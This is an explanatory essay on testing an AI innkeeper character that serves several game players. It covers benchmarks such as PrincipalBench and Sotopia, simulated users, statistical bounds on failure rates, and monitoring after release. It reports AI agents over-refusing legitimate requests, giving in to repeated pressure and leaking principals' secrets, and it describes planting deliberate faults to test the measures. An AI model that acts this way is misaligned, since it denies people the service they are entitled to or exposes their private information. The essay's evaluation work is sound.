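| Monitoring | What happens at full scale | Failures that nobody notices | No test secret gets out; staff overturn fewer than one in ten appealed refusals | Staff confirm a leak of private memory |

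These pass marks are judgements, since no study has established what players will tolerate. A studio can choose others, but should do so before it sees any results. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) recommends writing the tests first and then developing the system until it passes them. Otherwise a team may adjust its instructions until a few examples look good and stop there.

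### What to measure

To find out whether the innkeeper has favourites, staff can send it the same request, in the same words, from an account with Ana's history and from one with Emeka's. Suppose they do this with 200 requests that both players are entitled to make. In 182 pairs the answers match, in 14 only Ana gets what she asked for, and in 4 only Emeka does. Without favouritism, the 18 mismatched pairs should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would happen by chance about 3% of the time, so the studio should look for the cause.

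A leaked secret can't be made secret again, so the studio should count all the secrets that have ever leaked, not just those that leaked this week. Even a small risk adds up over many conversations. If the innkeeper has a 0.5% chance of revealing Dana's secret each evening Ana asks, the chance that it gets out over 40 such evenings is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%.

*It Takes Two* (2026) used a cumulative measure of this kind on CIMemories, a benchmark in which a fact about a user may be appropriate to share in one task but not in another. After 48 tasks, a small model without special training had inappropriately revealed about 26% of the facts, while a version trained to avoid such disclosures stayed below 5%. The exact figures should be treated with some caution because *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that a large part of the released CIMemories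 data lacks labels.

The test should also search the innkeeper's stored notes, because checking only the messages can make privacy look better than it is. When Gupta and colleagues gave agents memory under their strictest privacy instruction, improper disclosures in the agents' messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4%, but more private facts ended up in stores that the wrong person's agent could read.

The promise-keeping rate is the share of promises kept among those that came due and that nobody waived. If 50 promises came due, players waived 4 and the innkeeper kept 43, the rate is 43 out of 46, or 93%. Staff also need to read some transcripts, because a promise the innkeeper made aloud but never saved won't appear in the database.

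The studio should measure benefits separately for each player and each group. Suppose every player scores 6 for an ordinary week, and a new version of the innkeeper raises Ana, Ben and Chidi to 8, leaves Dana at 6 and lowers Emeka to 3. The average rises from 6 to 6.6, although Emeka has lost half his benefit and the two players outside the guild, Dana and Emeka, now average 4.5. The studio can calculate these scores from game records, such as waiting times, beds obtained and votes won.

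Staff should count wrongful refusals separately for newcomers, because newcomers are less likely to know that the character should have granted their request. To track persona drift, staff can do as researchers do and copy a conversation at intervals, then ask the character the same questions in each copy.

### Fixed cases

A fixed case is a situation with a known right answer. For example, the innkeeper should refuse when Ben asks for Dana's parcel. Each case like this needs a matching one where the right answer is yes, such as Dana asking for the parcel herself. Otherwise, an innkeeper that refused everyone would get a perfect score. Muses-Bench, by Yang and colleagues, also measures usefulness for this reason.

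Most of the test cases come from the studio's table of who decides what. Staff can vary the wording, the tone and the order in which people speak. They should run each case several times, because the model may get it right once and wrong the next time, and keep about a third of the cases hidden from whoever writes the innkeeper's instructions. Fixed cases are easy enough to repeat after every change, but in most of them a player asks once and accepts the answer, whereas Ben rarely accepts the first answer he gets.

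### PrincipalBench

PrincipalBench, released in June 2026, adds someone who pushes back. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, describe tests in which an AI agent acts for one principal while talking to somebody who may want something different. Its 75 items cover six kinds of failure, all of which could happen at the inn:

| Failure | Example from PrincipalBench | Equivalent at the inn |
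|---|---|---|
| Leakage | The agent tells a buyer the lowest price the seller would take | The innkeeper tells Ana that Dana is leaving |
| Capitulation | It accepts a low offer when the buyer threatens to walk away | It gives Ben the parcel at his tenth request |
| Posture | It remarks that the seller seems "pretty motivated" | It advises Ana not to rely on Dana in July |
| Authoring | It writes the seller's lowest price into an advertisement | It writes a guild notice that leaves Dana out of July's plans |
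| Moderation | It gives a director a clue to a witness's identity | It lets Ben work out who complained about him |
| Sanity | It refuses to share a harmless bread recipe | It refuses to give Dana her own parcel |

Each item gives the agent a briefing, usually with private facts and limits, and then another language model plays the other party over several turns. A leak probe searches the agent's words for each secret, using a list of alternative wordings, and a language model looks for paraphrases. Two more models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku, judge whether the agent did harm, which includes refusing a legitimate request. Li and Shi also discard any conversation in which the agent never replied, and a studio should do the same, because otherwise an agent that failed to reply due to a technical fault would appear to have kept every secret.

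They tested 13 models on 36 core items, with and without instructions about loyalty. Nine models did harm in at most 19.5% of conversations. The rate was much higher for GPT-5 mini (53.6%), GPT-5 (71.1%) and Qwen3.5-27B (75.3%), while GLM-4.6 fell in between at 46%.

A test that counted only leaks would have ranked the three worst models highest. They leaked in 3% of conversations, compared with 12% for the nine best models, but they failed to carry out a legitimate request in 67%, compared with 14% for the best nine.

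The core came from a set that Li and Shi had deliberately filled with harmless requests, which could have exaggerated the gap. But the gap remained when they used 24 newer items with a more even mix of failures. On those items, the better group was at or below 24%, and the retested over-refusing models were at 76% or more. The better group's weakness also changed, with leaks in 18% of conversations and missed requests in 9%. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, so the scores are a poor guide to which model a studio should choose today.

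Li and Shi's first remedy was a prompt with seven rules, including treating the other party as a stranger whose claims the agent couldn't verify and refusing without naming what it was withholding. In a single run, this cut Qwen3-32B's harm rate from 25% to 12%, but it didn't help the models that already refused too much. It also made an agent mistake its own principal for the stranger in 9 of 12 conversations designed to provoke this error. Adding a label to each message identifying the speaker reduced that to 3. The innkeeper's software can add such a label itself because it has access to the account behind each message.

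The second remedy was to train small models to imitate a larger one that had the seven rules. One small model's failures fell from 47.8 to 39.2 out of 108 by the first judge's count, but only from 42.6 to 41.4 by the second's, a drop that could easily be chance. Three judge models had agreed perfectly on 60 clear-cut conversations, but the two main judges hardly agreed at all on this model's borderline ones. A studio should therefore have people read the borderline cases before it relies on an automatic judge.

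With both remedies, the versions that leaked less generally refused more. Further rounds of training, reinforcement learning and four times as much data didn't change this. Li and Shi conclude that the trade-off is structural. Their results support this for the methods they tried, mostly on small models, but GLM-5.3 scored well on both privacy and usefulness in the office tests by Yang and colleagues. Software can also keep Dana's secret out of the model's input when Ana asks, which prevents the leak without making the innkeeper more suspicious of anyone.

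Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that handle customers' phone disputes, so the company has a commercial interest in the problem. The items and code are public, so others can check the results. The seven rules would need changes before an innkeeper could use them, because PrincipalBench has one principal throughout, while each player at the inn is a principal on some subjects and the other party on others.

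### Simulated groups over many sessions

In the second stage, language models play the guests. Concordia, an open-source program for such simulations, has a Game Master that decides the outcome of each action a character attempts. In one of its scenarios, which would suit the inn well, friends with different favourite pubs choose one for the evening, and some pubs close unexpectedly.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which 25 teams submitted agents. The organisers tested each agent as a "resident", in a majority of its own kind, and as a "visitor" among characters with other habits. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario called for skills such as persuasion or discouraging antisocial behaviour.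 All the agents used Gemma 2, a small model from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Its design is still useful because the final round used scenarios the teams hadn't seen. Several participants reported that their agents had done much better during practice. A studio that tests its innkeeper on the same five simulated guests every week could likewise end up with a character that suits only those five.

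Melting Pot is an older test suite built on the same principle, for agents that learn by trial and error in small simulated worlds. It has more than 50 worlds and 250 test scenarios, and its score is the average reward per tested agent. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed a contest with 23 teams. The winner used hand-written rules tailored to particular worlds, and the top entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that didn't need cooperation. Average reward can mislead, as it did with Cobot, because an agent may raise it by avoiding the skill under test.

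Sotopia puts two characters with private goals into a scene and scores them on whether they reach their goals, stay believable, learn something, keep secrets, preserve the relationship, respect social rules and gain materially. It has 450 tasks, 70 of which form a harder set, according to *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026).

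*LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) is the most relevant version for a persistent character. It joins 40 scenes between the same two characters. When the models received the full text of every earlier scene, they became less believable and reached fewer of their goals as the scenes went on. Some confused an old goal with the current one. Short summaries of each scene largely fixed this for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. But in five harder scenes that depended on something from the past, the models' goal scores dropped sharply, while the scores of people in the same scenes stayed steady. These are old models too, but the result suggests that testing each evening separately can miss failures of memory.

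The automatic judge, GPT-4, also got worse, rating later scenes too highly for believability. Goel and Zhu therefore added a checklist of eight faults, such as repeating sentences or copying the other character's personality, and deducted 5 of the 10 available points for each. Studio staff should read some of the last sessions in every simulation, because an automatic judge may be least reliable there.

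A reasonable simulation for the inn has 20 groups of five guests who meet over 40 sessions. Each group starts with ten planted secrets and ten promises that come due at different times. Some guests cooperate, one is new, and at least one lies, repeats refused requests or claims to speak for the moderator.

### How well simulated guests stand in for people

Simulated users tend to be too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users who brought the same 165 airline and shopping tasks to one customer-service agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of cases with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. As a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and wrote a short message in 1% of turns, compared with 29%. People also gave less information at once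 and were more likely to get angry.

Making the simulation harsher doesn't necessarily make it realistic. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes simulators trained on real users' messages. Assistants looked substantially worse when tested with them, revealing weaknesses that cooperative simulators had hidden. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, the agent also succeeded less often with four specialised models than with people, but the researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty following complex role-play instructions. Telling a general model to behave more like a person made some of its habits more human but lowered its overall resemblance to people.

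Test results also depend on which model simulates the users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people on tasks where its simulated success rate had been 60%. Some of the difference between simulated and human customers may be chance, because the study sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each.

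Seshadri and colleagues also found that the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation predicted the second group's results less accurately. A test in which all the simulated guests write alike won't show whether the innkeeper misunderstands Emeka because of how he writes.

Simulated groups also tend to disagree too little. In *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks*, Vijjini, Mysore and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of three to nine people with three different programs. Suggestions, information and agreement dominated the conversations, while disagreement, tension and hostility were rare, even though some of the tasks were negotiations. Left to themselves, a simulated Ana and Ben would probably settle the argument over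 the ghost story within a minute. The studio has to give its simulated guests incompatible goals and check in the transcripts that they quarrelled.

Researchers' checks on simulated users can fail too. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent. Three existing sets of checks each caught five or six faults, and none caught the favouritism. The researchers' own checks caught all ten, but they had designed them with such faults in mind.

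The studio can also test its own measures by planting known faults. Staff secretly tell one copy of the innkeeper to give the guild the best beds, and make another copy forget one promise in ten. If the results look normal, the measures have missed the faults and need fixing before anyone relies on them.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the innkeeper passes 300 independent trials without a single failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

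(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/300 = 1%

The studio can then say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. It may be much lower, but the trials can't show that. A rate of 1% would mean 1,000 failures a day for a service with 100,000 daily conversations, and five a day for a small inn with 500.

When no trial fails, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 trials. At that rate, the large service could still have ten failures a day. One failure among the 300 trials would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

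All this assumes that the trials are independent, and repeated trials with the same simulated guests are not. If a guest is too polite to press the innkeeper in the first conversation, the same guest will probably be too polite in the next 29. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of trials:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the total number of trials, *m* is the number with each guest, and *ρ* measures how alike one guest's trials are, from 0 (no more alike than trials with different guests) to 1 (identical). Suppose ten guests have 30 conversations each and *ρ* is 0.2. The 300 trials then count as 300 / 6.8, or about 44, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 7%. If *ρ* is 1, the 300 trials count as only ten, and the bound is about 26%. Staff can't estimate *ρ* from a record with no failures, so they have to take a value from earlier tests that did have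 failures.

Testing with more guests helps, but not if one model plays them all. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) warns that parts of a system that share a model can fail together. A model that plays the guests, the innkeeper and the judge could overlook the same thing in all three roles. Replies within a conversation aren't independent either, so 300 replies in one conversation are closer to one trial than to 300.

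Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. An innkeeper that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the studio tries ten versions of its instructions, all equally flawed, the chance that at least one passes all 300 is about 40%. Staff should therefore test the winning version again on cases they haven't used before.

A small studio can't run 30,000 good trials of everything. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) finds that models' failures follow patterns instead of spreading evenly, so the studio can spend most of its trials where it expects trouble, such as long conversations and requests on someone else's behalf. The failure rate in those trials will probably be higher than the overall rate, so staff shouldn't mistake one for the other. For rules in ordinary software, such as who may collect a parcel, programmers can also inspect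 the code, which gives better evidence than thousands of trials.

### A closed trial with real players

For the third stage, the studio might invite 60 players for six weeks, tell them what it is testing and delete the notes afterwards. The group should include newcomers, established friends and people who write English in different ways. The studio should ask a few of them to try to break the rules, as in the Agents of Chaos trial, because the language models in PrincipalBench can't match the rapport and outside knowledge that people use to persuade.

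Staff can give these players invented secrets to protect and to seek, so that a leak hurts nobody. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller set of the simulated cases that covers each area and includes easy and hard tasks, then checking whether the main conclusions still hold. If simulated guests preferred the innkeeper's new instructions but people prefer the old ones, the studio should go by the people's preference.

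The studio should also ask players how each request went. In the customer-service study, people thought the agent succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures. They also judged 33% of the conversations that it passed to be failures or only partial successes. Errors in the benchmark may explain part of the disagreement, but Dana could still be annoyed at having to ask four times even if the parcel reached the right person.

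If each of the 60 players has 20 conversations, the trial produces 1,200. With *ρ* at 0.2 again, these count as 250 independent conversations, so even if none of them contains a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.2%. The studio should release the innkeeper to a small share of players first and keep monitoring it, rather than extend the trial for years to lower that bound.

### After release

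The studio could begin with one player in twenty and admit more each week as long as the character keeps meeting the pass marks. Complaints alone will miss most problems, as they do with abusive voice chat. For example, if the character whispers Dana's secret to Ana, Dana may never find out and so can't complain.

Staff can look for leaks with test accounts. One account tells the innkeeper an invented secret, and weeks later another asks about it as a curious friend would. At 100 tests a day, the studio would reach 30,000 in 300 days, but it would need to keep changing the accounts and wording for the tests to be nearly independent. Software can also compare the innkeeper's replies with notes the listener isn't allowed to hear, and send suspicious matches to a person. Players should know that staff may read their conversations for this purpose.

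Appeals help reveal wrongful refusals. If staff overturn more than one in ten appealed refusals, the innkeeper is probably too strict, and they should check whether most of the people wrongly refused are newcomers. A low overturn rate is less informative, because Emeka may not know he can appeal.

When staff confirm a leak, they can stop the software from supplying private notes to the model, tell the people affected, and let the innkeeper keep renting rooms and delivering parcels while they find the cause. The innkeeper will treat Dana as a stranger for a few days, but that is better than revealing another of Dana's secrets to Ana.

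Much of this evidence stops applying when the underlying model is replaced, since 30,000 clean trials of the old model don't show how the new one will behave. The studio should repeat the fixed cases and the simulations during the 30 days' notice it gives players, and use the trial room for a short version of the closed trial. If the new model fails and the supplier is about to withdraw the old one, the innkeeper should reopen without private memory until the new model passes.
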